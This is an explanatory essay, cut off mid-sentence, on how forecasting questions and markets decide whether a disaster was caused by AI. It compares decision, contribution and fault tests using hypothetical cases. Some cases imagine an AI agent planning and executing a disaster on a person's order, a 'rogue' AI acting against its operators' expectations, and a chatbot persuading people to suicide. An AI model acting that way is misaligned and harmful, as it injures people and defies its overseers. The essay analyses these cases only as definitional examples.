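# When does a disaster count as caused by AI? The decision test and its rivals in forecasting questions

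## How a forecasting question decides that AI caused a disaster

A forecasting question is about a future event, and people answer it by assigning probabilities to the possible outcomes. A growing number of these questions are about disasters caused by AI, such as whether one will kill a hundred people by 2028 or do a billion dollars of damage. Question writers have to define "caused by AI", and they have defined it in different ways.

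Two forecasting questions about whether AI caused a disaster can resolve differently even if everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose a small group uses a chatbot as a research assistant to develop a weapon. The chatbot finds papers, explains methods and corrects mistakes. The group then picks the target and the day without it, and the attack kills several hundred people. If a question requires that an AI took part in the decisions that led to the disaster, it resolves No, because the people made those decisions alone. If it requires only that the disaster would not have happened without AI, it resolves Yes, provided the group could not have built the weapon by itself.

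### What the resolution criteria do

Most questions on Metaculus, a large forecasting site, take the form "Will X happen by date Y?", "When will X occur?" or "What will the value of X be?". Forecasters answer with probabilities, and they learn how well they did only when somebody resolves the question, which means closing it with an official answer. The written rules for resolving a question are its resolution criteria. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* calls them "the backbone of any forecasting question" and advises writers to define every term, even if it seems pedantic, and to say in advance how the question should resolve in plausible edge cases.

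Metaculus compares a question's resolution criteria to a legal contract. Forecasters who take part agree to be scored by them, and the criteria override the question's background text. If two careful readers think the criteria describe different events, one of them will probably get a poor score through no fault of their own. Their forecasts are also less useful to everyone else, because the average of the two isn't a forecast of either event.

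The probability therefore applies to the event that the criteria describe, even if the headline suggests a different one. In its *Question Approval Checklist*, Metaculus has moderators check that a headline implies neither more nor less than the criteria. Even a small difference can change the answer. In a survey that closed on June 10, 2026, researchers asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days later, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two models made by the AI company Anthropic. Although most newspaper readers would have called this a yes, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that it did not meet the criterion, because Anthropic had already released the models.

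Metaculus also recommends a check that it credits to Philip Tetlock, a political scientist who studies forecasting. The check is whether a clairvoyant who could see the future would be able to say definitively whether the question's criteria were met. One of Metaculus's examples of a question that does poorly on this check is whether an AI will exhibit a goal that its human creators did not supply, because it is unclear how to define such a goal or tell it from another kind. "Will AI cause a disaster?" has the same problem. The clairvoyant could read every message between the group and its chatbot and count the dead, but would still need to know what the author meant by "cause".

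The question writer has to choose what "caused" means, because more facts won't settle it. Some meanings are harder to apply than others. Finding out whether a group could have built its weapon without a chatbot, for example, might take months, and Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless it judges them important enough.

### Who gives the official answer

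Manifold, the other site with many questions on AI disasters, is a prediction market that uses play money called mana. Anyone can open a market. Traders buy shares in Yes or No, and a Yes share pays one mana if the question resolves Yes and nothing if it resolves No. A price of half a mana therefore implies a probability of 50%. A trader who thinks the chance is 60% expects to gain a tenth of a mana on each Yes share bought at that price, and buying pushes the price up. According to Manifold's *FAQ*, a market's creator also resolves it and may use their own judgment. Moderators overturn a resolution only in exceptional circumstances. A creator who thinks the outcome lies between Yes and No can resolve to a percentage, while moderators or staff can cancel a market and return the mana.

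On Manifold, a loosely worded question's creator can usually decide later what it meant. This helps when a strange case turns up, but it can hurt traders who read the question differently. Some of the disaster markets also run to 2040 or 2100, and their creators may have lost interest in the site by then. Manifold has separate guidance on when other people may resolve an abandoned market, but it starts from cases where the resolution is obvious, and it rarely is when causation is disputed.

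Forecasters on Metaculus enter probabilities directly instead of trading, and the site combines them into a Community Prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. When a question resolves, each forecaster gets a score. In Metaculus's own example, a forecaster who stays at 80% for all five days of a question that resolves Yes earns 70 baseline points, and one who spends four of the days at 20% loses 68. A wrong forecast would lose the same number of points whether the forecaster misjudged the world or only misread "caused by AI".

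Only administrators can resolve a public question on Metaculus. Besides resolving it as Yes or No, they can resolve it as Ambiguous when it is unclear what happened, for instance because reports conflict, or annul it when the facts are clear but the question is unclear. If investigators could not establish whether a human or an AI was flying an aircraft when it crashed, the question might be resolved as Ambiguous. A question about the attack with the chatbot's help might be annulled if the criteria gave no guidance on help of that kind. Forecasters receive no score in either case. For the few questions it considers most consequential, Metaculus appoints a Resolution Council, a person or group with the authority to choose the answer that fits best.

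Expert panels invite their members. The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. *Introducing LEAP* lists more than 300 computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists, along with 60 "superforecasters", named for their accuracy in earlier tournaments, and 1,400 members of the public. The institute's researchers write the questions and send them out in regular waves. Panelists also explain their forecasts, and the first three waves produced 1.7 million words of explanation, which can show what event a forecaster had in mind.

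Even professionals can misinterpret their own questions. In an early question, the institute asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each of three scenarios as the closest match to the real state of AI. The average answer for the "rapid progress" scenario was 23%, which the institute at first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. It corrected its wording after readers objected in the comments on *Introducing LEAP* that a predicted share of votes is not a probability, because someone can be almost certain that 23% of the panel will choose a given scenario.

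The survey of May and June 2026 included a question about an "AI-driven event" that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that panelists most often pictured errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems, then transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. This is a broad reading of "AI-driven", since it includes events in which a person chooses the harm. A question limited to disasters that an AI helped to decide on would probably exclude some of those events.

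### Where the line about weapons comes from

Alvin Ånestrand stated the distinction in a 2025 survey of the disaster questions on Manifold and Metaculus. He wrote that an event counts for one of them, Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, only if the AI is involved in the decisions leading to the disaster. The event does not count if the AI simply helps a human develop new weapons and has no part in the decision making. From here on, "assistance" means help of this sort, whether research, design or code, to people who still choose the goal, plan and use themselves.

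Ånestrand was summarizing the rules of a single market, and his summary matches an answer that the market's creator, Oleg Eterevsky, had given him in the comments that February. Neither platform has made this test a standard. Another Manifold market from the same survey, on a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, also counts disasters in which people misuse AI. If the group with the chatbot had killed a million people, the first market could have resolved No and the second Yes.

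### Five cases and five tests

Five cases cover most of the disagreements between the rules. In each case, the harm is large enough to meet the question's threshold and the software is advanced enough to count as AI, so only the cause is in doubt.

- Weapon: Some people develop a weapon with help from an AI. They then choose to use it.
- Order: A person tells an AI agent, a system that can carry out long tasks by itself, to cause a disaster. The agent makes the plan and carries it out.
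- Strike: In a war, an AI system proposes targets and an officer approves them. Civilians die in the attack that follows.
- Crash: An AI is piloting an aircraft. The aircraft crashes.
- Building: An AI designs a building. The building collapses.

Eterevsky's list of examples on Manifold includes an AI-piloted crash and the collapse of an AI-designed building. It also includes a military strike, but one that the operators did not intend. The descriptions above deliberately leave out whether the people with the weapon could have managed without AI, how long the officer looked at each target, and whether an engineer checked the drawings. Under some rules, the answer depends on facts like these.

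The rules themselves fall into five families.

- Decision test: the event counts only if an AI took part in the decisions that led to the harm.
- Contribution test: the event counts if AI contributed enough to it, which usually means that AI was a "but-for" cause, something without which the event would not have happened.
- Malfunction test: the event counts only if an AI behaved in a way its operators did not expect.
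- Intention test: the event counts only if no human in charge of the AI meant the harm to happen.
- Fault test: the event counts only if the AI, and not a human, is the one mainly to blame.

Sometimes the test is in the question's title, as with Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*. More often it is in the detailed rules. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* counts an AI as "rogue" only if it takes actions that its operators did not expect and could not reasonably have predicted. Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* defines "will cause" to mean that the AI was the primary cause, and suggests thinking about this in terms of who is legally or morally at fault.

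Some questions combine the tests. Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040* sets three conditions, and an event must meet all of them before its deaths count. The system must have relied on AI for its decisions, which is close to the decision test. It must have done something that most smart people would call malicious, reckless or poor judgment, which adds a test of fault. Finally, an AI that was correctly following the orders of an authorized human does not count, which is part of the intention test.

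## The decision test: whether the AI took part in deciding

The rules of Eterevsky's market on $1 billion of losses are less consistent than Ånestrand's summary suggests. Eterevsky wrote a few paragraphs of rules and later added to them in replies to traders. Some of the rules require the AI to have taken part in deciding, but others let an event count when the AI decided very little.

### The written rules

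Eterevsky introduces the Manifold market by saying that people are using AI in more and more high-stakes situations, so a mistake by an AI could do a lot of damage. The threshold is $1 billion in damage, with each death counted as $10 million. A hundred deaths would meet it, as would 40 deaths and $600 million of other damage.

The incident should be "a direct consequence of the AI's decisions, actions or output". An action could be a command an agent runs on a server. Output could be anything a model produces, including a drawing or code that somebody uses months later. Because "or" joins the three terms, output alone is enough, even if the AI made no decision in the ordinary sense.

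So only the word "direct" excludes the many roundabout ways output can lead to harm, and Eterevsky doesn't define the word. Suppose a chatbot gives a chemical plant the wrong temperature for a reaction, an operator enters it, and the plant explodes. The explosion is a consequence of the chatbot's output, but readers could disagree about whether it is direct, since the operator acted in between.

The incident must also be one that would not have happened without the AI's involvement. This but-for condition is the core of the contribution test, and here it applies in addition to directness. If a missile destroys an airliner that an AI is flying, the event fails the condition, because the missile would have destroyed the airliner with a human pilot too. Eterevsky's examples also include a stricter version. A military strike has to be one that wouldn't have happened under manual direction, but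 a cyberattack has to be one that wouldn't be possible without AI. If a skilled team of hackers could have taken Gmail offline but never tried, an AI-led attack that did so would meet the looser condition but fail the stricter one.

The system at fault must be "a sufficiently advanced AI model". Ordinary software bugs don't qualify, and neither do simple models with a narrow purpose, such as reading text from images or recognizing speech. A system trained only to fly aircraft is narrow but not simple, so it probably qualifies. However, Eterevsky referred to "a sufficiently general AI" in a comment, and a dedicated autopilot might not be general enough.

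All the damage has to come from a single event. One of Eterevsky's examples, a chatbot that convinces 100 people to commit suicide, would qualify but fits this rule loosely, since the deaths would presumably happen in different places over weeks or months. A hundred deaths in separate accidents with self-driving cars presumably wouldn't qualify, even if all the cars ran the same software. Other markets set a time limit instead. Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* adds up the deaths over three days for which self-driving cars are at fault. Manifold's *Will AI be directly responsible for causing an accident* treats connected incidents within 24 hours as one accident if they are due to the same AI system.

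Eterevsky's list of qualifying incidents also includes an AI-led cyberattack that causes a major outage or leak. He generally excludes stock market swings. For example, a company's shares might fall because its chatbot said something embarrassing, or an AI might set off a crash from which prices soon recover, like the "flash crash" of 2010. This exclusion limits the kind of loss that counts, whatever part the AI played in causing it.

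The original text comes closest to a decision test in a passage on deepfakes and AI-generated libel. If people only use an AI as a tool, as they would use Photoshop, the harm doesn't count. If people start a campaign but an AI largely leads it, the harm counts, even if people chose the campaign's purpose. Eterevsky reserved N/A for anything in between.

### The creator's rulings

Traders soon asked about cases that the text didn't settle. Eterevsky's earliest rulings date from the spring of 2024 or before. One trader thought the outcome would be ambiguous if people failed to make the regular checks on an AI that a contract required. Eterevsky called this "a clear YES" because the incident would be due to unintended actions of the AI, so human negligence is no reason to resolve No.

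In the same reply, he wrote that he was "more on the edge" about an AI that follows orders, and gave the example of terrorists who use ChatGPT to build a bomb. He would count the attack if ChatGPT invented a new type of bomb that made a much bigger explosion possible, but not if the terrorists built a normal bomb they could have built from a manual.

The next ruling came in the summer of 2024, after a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. A trader suggested that the market's event might already have happened, if ChatGPT or a similar model had written the bug. Nobody offered evidence that one had. Eterevsky replied that he would hesitate to attribute the problem fully to the AI if a human had "reviewed, edited and submitted" the code. He pointed out that many programmers use smart autocomplete, and nobody blames AI for the bugs in their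 code.

Ånestrand asked whether a disaster would count if someone instructed an AI to cause it. "Depends on who is planning the disaster", Eterevsky replied in February 2025. He said it would count if the human simply gave the order without specifying any details, but not if the human used the AI as, for example, a "research assistant" without giving it overall control.

Manifold added an AI-written summary of this last answer to the market's description on February 6, 2025. The replies about skipped checks, bombs and reviewed code stayed in the comments. The description was still the same in October 2025, so a trader who read nothing else would have learned about the research assistant but missed the other replies.

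### Where the rulings conflict

Those two rulings are hard to reconcile. Terrorists who get a bomb design from ChatGPT and then decide where and when to set it off have kept overall control, so their attack shouldn't count under the February 2025 answer. Under the earlier answer it should, provided the design is new and the explosion much bigger.

Eterevsky measured different things in the two answers. For the bomb, he compared the attack with what the terrorists could have done from a manual, which is how the contribution test works. When he answered Ånestrand, he looked at who did the planning. An AI that invents an explosive may be indispensable to an attack it had no part in planning. That case would pass Eterevsky's but-for condition, and the result would then depend on whether the attack was a direct consequence of the AI's output. An AI agent that plans and directs an arson attack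 has overall control, though its operator could have set the fire without it. The arson would fail the but-for condition, at least if the operator would have gone ahead alone.

Inventing a bomb may be more than research assistance, because the AI then chooses the means of the attack. But Eterevsky required overall control, which an inventor doesn't have if other people choose the target, the day and whether to attack. A trader could also treat the newer answer as replacing the older one, especially since only the newer one is in the description. Ånestrand hadn't asked about inventions, though, and Eterevsky didn't withdraw what he had written about them. Ordinary help with a weapon very probably leads to a No, but the outcome is uncertain for a weapon that an AI really invented.

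Eterevsky's list includes the collapse of a building that an AI designed. The AI doesn't decide to put the building up, and people build it, but the collapse still counts, presumably because a design is output. If being "involved in the decisions" means having a say in whether to go ahead, Ånestrand's summary leaves out an event that the rules include.

One could defend the summary by saying that designing a building consists of decisions, such as how thick to make a column, and that the AI made the fatal one. This is reasonable, but it would also apply to weapons, since an AI that designs a bomb decides on its parts and quantities. A better distinction is that the building collapses because its design is bad, while the bomb works as designed and does no harm until somebody chooses to use it. "Direct" might then mean that no human decision to do harm comes between the AI's output and the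 disaster. That reading fits the building and the research assistant but not the new type of bomb, and Eterevsky never stated it.

The ruling on reviewed code also matters for buildings, because engineers normally check the drawings. If an engineer was supposed to check the drawings and didn't, the collapse would count, by analogy with the skipped checks. If the engineer checked them, changed a few things and submitted them, the collapse might not count. A Yes is therefore less likely when the engineer is more careful, even if the flaw and the number of deaths are the same.

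The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini addressed this problem in the question behind Manifold's market on thousands of deaths. In his version, the collapse of an AI-designed bridge counts if no human reviewed the design. If an engineer works with an AI system that is known to be fallible, then reviews and signs off on the design, any failure is the human's fault. Carlini's rule is clearer than Eterevsky's, but it puts all the blame on the engineer who signs off, even one who approved a thousand pages of drawings in an afternoon.

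### Five parts of a decision

"The decision" behind a disaster is usually several decisions, and different people or systems may make them. They can be divided into five parts.

- Choosing the goal: settling what the activity is for, such as killing people, winning a battle or flying passengers to another city.
- Making the plan: working out the steps that lead to the goal.
- Selecting targets or means: picking the people or places to attack, or the tools, materials and settings to use.
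- Giving approval: letting a plan or proposal go ahead, with the power to stop it.
- Carrying out: performing the steps.

Carrying out a plan is more an action than a decision, but it involves many small choices, and an AI agent that hits an obstacle halfway through may have to change the plan. In the crash and building cases, people's goal was a flight or a building, not harm. A decision test has to include decisions by people or systems that expected no disaster, or it would exclude every accident.

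Here is who does what in the five test cases, as far as their descriptions go.

| Case | Goal | Plan | Targets or means | Approval | Carrying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | People | People | People, with help from the AI | People | People |
| Order | A person | AI | AI | The person, by giving the order | AI |
| Strike | People | People | AI proposes targets | An officer | The armed forces |
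| Crash | People | People or AI | AI | Nobody, for most actions in flight | AI |
| Building | People | AI | AI | Not stated | Builders |

On the loosest reading of the decision test, an AI takes part in deciding if it does any one of the five parts. This would include the strike, because the AI selected the targets from which the officer chose. It might even include the weapon, if the group asked the chatbot which of several designs to build and followed its advice. Deciding is then hard to distinguish from assisting, since good advice often determines what people do.

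A narrower reading requires the AI to control the plan. People may choose the goal, but the AI has to work out the steps and select the means. This is close to Eterevsky's answer to Ånestrand and to his rule about deepfake campaigns. It also explains why he would count the chatbot that talks people into suicide even though the victims carry out the act, since the chatbot only has to keep steering the conversation.

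An even narrower reading requires that no human approved the AI's specific choices before they took effect. Manifold's market on an accident with 500 deaths comes close. The AI's "autonomous decisions or actions" must be the primary cause, and an official investigation must find that the AI was the direct cause. If the AI only contributed, or if the main cause was human error, misuse or a human overriding the AI, the market resolves No. It also excludes intentional acts such as terrorist attacks. The order case therefore doesn't count, even though the agent did nearly everything itself.

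If the test also required the AI to choose the goal, none of the five cases would count, because people chose the goal in all of them. Even in the crash, people chose the destination. This requirement would be far too strict for a question about accidents, although it might suit one about AI systems that turn against people.

The table below applies the three usable readings and Eterevsky's own rules to each case.

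| Case | AI did any part | AI controlled the plan | No human approved | Eterevsky's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | Only if the AI chose the means | No | No | No for research help; unclear for a new and much stronger weapon |
| Order | Yes | Yes | Yes, if nobody approved the agent's plan | Yes, if the person left the details to the agent |
| Strike | Yes | No | No | Probably no |
| Crash | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
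| Building | Yes | Yes | Only if nobody approved the drawings | Yes, but doubtful if an engineer reviewed and edited them |

The crash is the only case that gets the same answer in every column. The answer for the order case depends largely on how detailed the order was. Eterevsky ruled on a person who specifies nothing and on one who keeps overall control, but most real orders would fall between the two. Somebody who tells an agent to black out a particular city on a particular night has chosen the target and the time, but the agent still has to find a way into the grid's computers, get past its defenses and decide which equipment to switch off. Since a deepfake campaign counts if an AI "largely" leads it, the natural extension is to count an order if the agent did most of the planning. The blackout order would probably count under that rule, though probably not if the person had written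 out every step and the agent only executed them.

The strike is hard to classify for a different reason. Eterevsky's example doesn't cover it, because an officer who approves a target intends the strike, though perhaps not the civilian deaths. His list isn't exhaustive, so the strike could still qualify under the general rule as a direct consequence of the AI's output, since the officer would never have attacked that address if the system hadn't proposed it. But the approval resembles the programmer's review of the code, which made Eterevsky hesitate, and an intended strike lacks the "unintended actions" that made the skipped checks a clear Yes. A No is more likely, at least when the officer really examined the target.

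### How the MIT taxonomy sorts the same causes

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a large catalogue of AI risks, also divides causes by whether a human or an AI made the decision. It gathers descriptions of risks from other researchers' frameworks and classifies them by cause and by type of harm. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) hosts the database, which had grown to 1,725 risks from 74 documents by March 2026. Its "causal taxonomy" records which entity causes a risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether the risk occurs before or after deployment. The entity has three possible values.

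- Human: a decision or action by humans causes the risk.
- AI: a decision or action by an AI system causes the risk.
- Other: the risk arises from the interaction of humans and AI rather than from either alone, or the cause is ambiguous or unspecified.

The researchers could classify 1,480 of the risks this way. They put 42% under AI, 38% under Human and 20% under Other. They count an outcome as intentional if it is an expected result of pursuing a goal. By that definition, 35% of the risks are intentional and 35% are unintentional, while the descriptions of the other 30% don't make the intent clear. Most of the risks (62%) occur after deployment and 13% occur before it, while the rest span both or have no specified timing.

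The combinations are more informative for the decision test. About 23% of all the risks are caused by humans intentionally and 9% by humans unintentionally. For AI the pattern is reversed, with about 8% intentional and 20% unintentional. Authors who write about AI risk mostly have in mind people who misuse AI on purpose and AI systems that do harm by accident. The weapon is a typical example of the first and the crash of the second, and under most versions of the decision test the weapon is a No and the crash is a Yes.

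The taxonomy and Eterevsky's market classify some other cases differently, even though both use the words "decision" and "action". Slattery and colleagues put improper use of AI under Human. The weapon case belongs there, and the order case most naturally does too, although Eterevsky would count it as caused by the AI. He gives more weight to whoever plans the disaster, while Slattery and colleagues, in how they treat misuse, give more to the person who wanted it.

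The strike also probably falls under Human. Autonomous weapons can identify and attack targets without human oversight, but Slattery and colleagues mostly attribute the risks to purposeful decisions by the people who control the weapons. They add that such weapons can fail in ways nobody intended. If a weapon that selects and attacks its own targets usually falls under Human, a system that waits for an officer's approval should too, unless the description stresses the interaction between officer and machine, in which case it would fit under Other.

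Even the crash could change category, because the researchers classified each risk by the cause that the original author presented as the main one, without adding their own interpretation. The crash would go under AI if the author wrote that an AI pilot misjudged the landing, but under Human if the author blamed the engineers who chose poor training data, which the researchers list among the human causes. The building could change category in the same way. Following the original author's account is a sensible way to catalogue what people have written, but it would work badly as a resolution rule, since the answer could depend on how the first news reports described the accident.

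The 42% is a share of the risk descriptions in the literature, and a risk that ten frameworks mention can appear ten times, however unlikely it is. The database doesn't record likelihood or severity, so the figure isn't an estimate of how many future disasters an AI's decisions will cause. A single reviewer classified each risk, and the researchers haven't tested whether outsiders would classify them the same way.

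Most of the 20% under Other probably reflects vague wording rather than harm that humans and AI cause together. Risks whose descriptions also leave the intent unclear make up about 12 of those 20 percentage points. The short definitions in *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's website, describe the category as "some other reason or ambiguous" and don't mention interaction. Slattery and colleagues accept that sorting risks into human and AI causes is a simplification, because many risks arise from the two together. They found that the frameworks they collected rarely explained how.

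## The contribution test: whether the harm would have happened without AI

Under the contribution test, whoever resolves the question works out whether the disaster would still have happened without the AI's part in it. They don't have to determine which decisions people made and which machines made.

### The tournament's definition

The Forecasting Research Institute used a version of this test in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100, with extinction defined as a world population below 5,000. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reused the question in interviews with 24 AI experts and superforecasters, and it restates the definition. Extinction counts as due to AI if AI was its "direct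 or proximate cause". The definition's but-for clause also covers events that would not have happened, or would have been "extremely unlikely", without the "substantial involvement" of AI during the preceding year. The question was later posted on Metaculus with the same clause, as *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024).

A direct cause leads to the deaths with nothing important in between, as when an AI fires a weapon it controls. "Proximate cause" is a legal term for a cause close enough to the harm to justify holding someone responsible. Lawyers disagree about when a person's free choice to do harm stops earlier causes from counting as proximate, so these terms alone would leave it doubtful whether AI caused the deaths if a person chose to use the weapon.

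The but-for clause removes most of the doubt. McCaslin and colleagues write that the definition "encompasses" events that would not have happened without AI, so these events count, with no exception for disasters that people chose. The clause doesn't require every qualifying event to meet it, so the definition might also cover deaths that an AI directly caused but that something else would have caused anyway.

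"Substantial involvement" has no further definition. It presumably rules out trivial uses, such as a chatbot that corrected the spelling in the attackers' emails. The one-year limit rules out old causes, such as an AI that helped to design the laboratory's computer chips a decade earlier. But it also excludes a weapon that a group finishes with AI help in 2030 and stores until 2032, unless the group uses AI again in the meantime. A slow pandemic is harder to classify, because "the event" could be either the release of the pathogen or the moment when the population falls below 5,000. If the population falls that far two years after the release, AI help shortly before the release is recent enough only if the release is the event.

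So the weapon case can pass the test. Suppose the chatbot found the mistake that had spoiled every earlier batch, nobody in the group could have found it without the chatbot, and the attack followed four months later. AI's involvement was substantial and recent, and the attack would have failed without it. The tournament's question would also require near-extinction, but its causal clause works the same way for a hundred deaths.

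### Weaker and stronger versions

Manifold's *Will there be a massive catastrophe caused by AI before 2030?*, the market on a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, has a looser causation requirement. The harm must be "directly attributable to AI", but it can qualify if people use AI capabilities to cause it, whether by misuse or in a conflict. AI doesn't have to be necessary for the harm. An army that killed a million people with AI-guided missiles would very probably meet the criteria even if its older missiles could have killed as many. The weapon case would usually count too, although a trader could dispute that the harm was "directly attributable" to AI if the chatbot had only found a few papers.

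One question in *Conditional Trees* uses only but-for causation. McCaslin and colleagues asked interviewees for warning signs of AI risk and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. One interviewee's warning sign was companies using AI "for substantial decision-making" doing damage on the scale of major oil spills and not responding to feedback. In the finished question, a company with a market value or revenue of at least $1 billion must cause $10 billion in damage or 1,000 deaths by 2045, and an expert panel must conclude that this would not have occurred without AI systems the company used. Harm of the same general type and size must follow within five years.

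The interviewee described something close to a decision test, but the question writers wrote a contribution test. Suppose an oil company uses AI to read seismic surveys and drills where the AI found oil, and the well blows out because the crew skipped a pressure test. Without the AI, the company would have drilled somewhere else, so this blowout would not have happened. The interviewee was presumably worried about something different. When the question writers compared drafts, they considered false positives of this kind and how feasible each draft would be to resolve. They may have thought a panel could answer the but-for question more easily.

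Another of the 75 questions has a condition that is met by a credible report that an AI "was used to create a weapon" capable of causing 100,000 deaths, even if no disaster follows. The interviewee wanted to know whether AI would be used to make a pandemic virus or something similarly destructive, so the question had to count AI assistance.

Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) uses a stricter test. In its AI question, forecasters assume that a catastrophe has killed at least 10% of the world's population within five years, and they estimate the probability that AI was responsible. The catastrophe must result "principally from the deployment" of AI systems, which is stricter because a disaster can have dozens of but-for causes but few principal ones. If people design a pathogen with a chatbot's help and release it, most readers would probably call the release the principal cause.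 The attack also fits more naturally under the series' questions about biological catastrophes. The AI question's title refers to an AI "failure-mode", and a chatbot that gives accurate advice on weapons hasn't failed in the usual sense, although its safeguards have.

### How unlikely is "extremely unlikely"?

Applying the but-for clause to a weapon requires knowing what the attackers could have done without AI. Uplift is how much AI help raises a person's chance of doing something. Researchers can estimate it with a trial in which everyone attempts the same task, some with an AI and others with only the internet. The trial produces an average for people like the participants, but whoever resolves a question about a real attack needs the figure for one particular group, whose members may be dead or have reasons to lie about their skills.

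Suppose the figures were known. The table gives invented ones for four groups that try to build a weapon.

| Group | Chance of success with AI | Chance of success without AI | Chance that a successful group would have succeeded anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 5% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Trained team | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| State laboratory | 75% | 60% | 80% |
| Lone amateur | 0.6% | 0.5% | 83% |

The last column is the chance of success without AI divided by the chance with it. Out of 1,000 groups of novices, 50 would succeed with AI and one would succeed without it. If every group that would succeed without AI would also succeed with it, that one group is among the 50. A group that succeeded with AI therefore had a one in 50 chance, or 2%, of succeeding without it.

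McCaslin and colleagues don't put a number on "extremely unlikely". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses the phrase for probabilities of 5% or less, which is a reasonable cut-off here. The cut-off could apply to either of the last two columns, and the result for the lone amateur depends on which one is used. The amateur's chance of success without AI was 0.5%, well below the cut-off, but the AI barely raised it, so an amateur who succeeded with AI would probably have succeeded without it.

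For the largest disasters, the chance without AI is a poor guide because it is nearly always tiny. Extinction in any given year is extremely unlikely with or without AI. If a low chance without AI were enough, every extinction with substantial AI involvement would pass, and the but-for clause would add nothing. The last column is the better reading because it takes into account that the attack succeeded and removes only the AI.

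On this reading, a 5% cut-off means AI has to make success at least twenty times as likely. The novices' attack passes, because the AI made them fifty times as likely to succeed. The trained team's attack fails, because the AI made them only four times as likely to succeed, even though they would probably have failed without it. Civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely true than not. By that standard, AI only has to more than double the chance of success, so the trained team's attack would count. The question about companies specifies no probability, so a panel could choose either standard.

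The result also depends on how one describes the event. Suppose 100 groups of novices each attempt an attack independently. At least one is almost certain to succeed with AI, and the chance is still about 10% without it. The particular attack that happened was extremely unlikely without AI, but there was about a 10% chance that some group would carry out an attack of that kind. The tournament's wording fits either description.

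"Without AI" is also ambiguous. If the group had lost access to its chatbot, it might have carried out the attack with another company's. The attack would then have depended on AI, but not on that particular chatbot. Forecasting questions are usually about AI in general, so the relevant comparison is with a world without any AI. For a law that regulates a particular developer, the comparison with a world without that developer's chatbot may matter more.

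### Where but-for causation fails

Lawyers and philosophers have long known that but-for causation gives strange answers in some cases. In a standard example, two fires merge and burn down a house, when either fire would have been enough. The house would still have burned down if one of the fires had been absent, so neither is a but-for cause.

The same thing could happen in a cyberattack if an AI agent and a crew of human hackers broke into the same power grid on the same night, and each did enough to black it out. Under a strict but-for rule, the AI agent didn't cause the blackout, and the question about companies would resolve No if the agent belonged to a company. The tournament's definition works better here, because the agent could still be a direct cause.

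One repair is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A factor counts as a cause if it was a needed part of some set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the result. The agent's attack and the grid's weak defenses were enough together, and the attack was a needed part of that set, so the agent counts. The test also handles backup plans. Suppose a person orders an agent to black out the grid and keeps hackers on standby in case the agent fails. The agent still counts as a cause, even though the blackout would have happened without it, because the hackers never attacked and so aren't among the actual conditions.

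The test is harder to apply when AI only speeds up a harm. Suppose a group uses AI to build a weapon in 2029 that it would otherwise have finished in 2031, and carries out an attack with it that year. The 2029 attack wouldn't have happened without AI, but an almost identical one would have followed two years later. There is a case for calling the AI a cause, since a murderer causes a death even though the victim would have died eventually. But if any change of date were enough, an AI that saved the group an afternoon would also be a but-for cause.

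Tying the test to a question's deadline makes the forecasts incoherent. Under such a rule, AI caused the disaster if no similar disaster would have occurred before the question closed. The attack of 2029 would count for a question that closes at the end of 2029, but not for one that closes in 2100, because the group would have attacked by then anyway. Yet anything that resolves a "before 2030" question as Yes should also resolve a "before 2100" question as Yes. The criteria could avoid this with a fixed allowance, counting AI help if it brought the disaster forward by at least a year, whatever the closing date. The tournament's one-year limit doesn't do this, since it restricts when the AI was involved and not how much sooner it made the disaster happen.

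The contribution test also counts background conditions that are part of nearly everything. Fires need oxygen, but fire investigators don't give oxygen as the cause. AI may be becoming a condition of this kind. In the survey of May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability of a global catastrophe from any cause and of one due to AI. Forecasters who attributed a larger share of the risk to AI argued that AI is becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it. Others rejected this and treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks in their own right.

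The two groups may disagree partly about the world and partly about what counts as caused by AI. If generals plan a war with AI software, AI has been substantially involved within a year, and the war might have gone differently without it. But if two governments were determined to fight over a border, few people would call the result an AI catastrophe. To find out what the AI contributed, one has to imagine replacing it with whatever the generals would otherwise have used, such as more staff officers planning more slowly, and ask whether the war would still kill as many people. Removing AI from the entire world would also change hospitals, factories and the enemy's army, and nobody could say with confidence what would have followed.

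Financial losses raise a similar difficulty. When AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek became popular in early 2025, technology companies lost roughly $1 trillion in market value. The losses wouldn't have occurred without AI, but AI caused them only by working well at low cost. The criteria of Manifold's massive catastrophe market don't explicitly exclude such losses, and $1 trillion is ten times its threshold. Its creator almost certainly had a different kind of event in mind, as the words "directly attributable" suggest.

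### How California, New York and the OECD draw the line

Legislators have mostly avoided a strict but-for test. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of "frontier models", which take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the enacted text. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things, which Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes along these lines:

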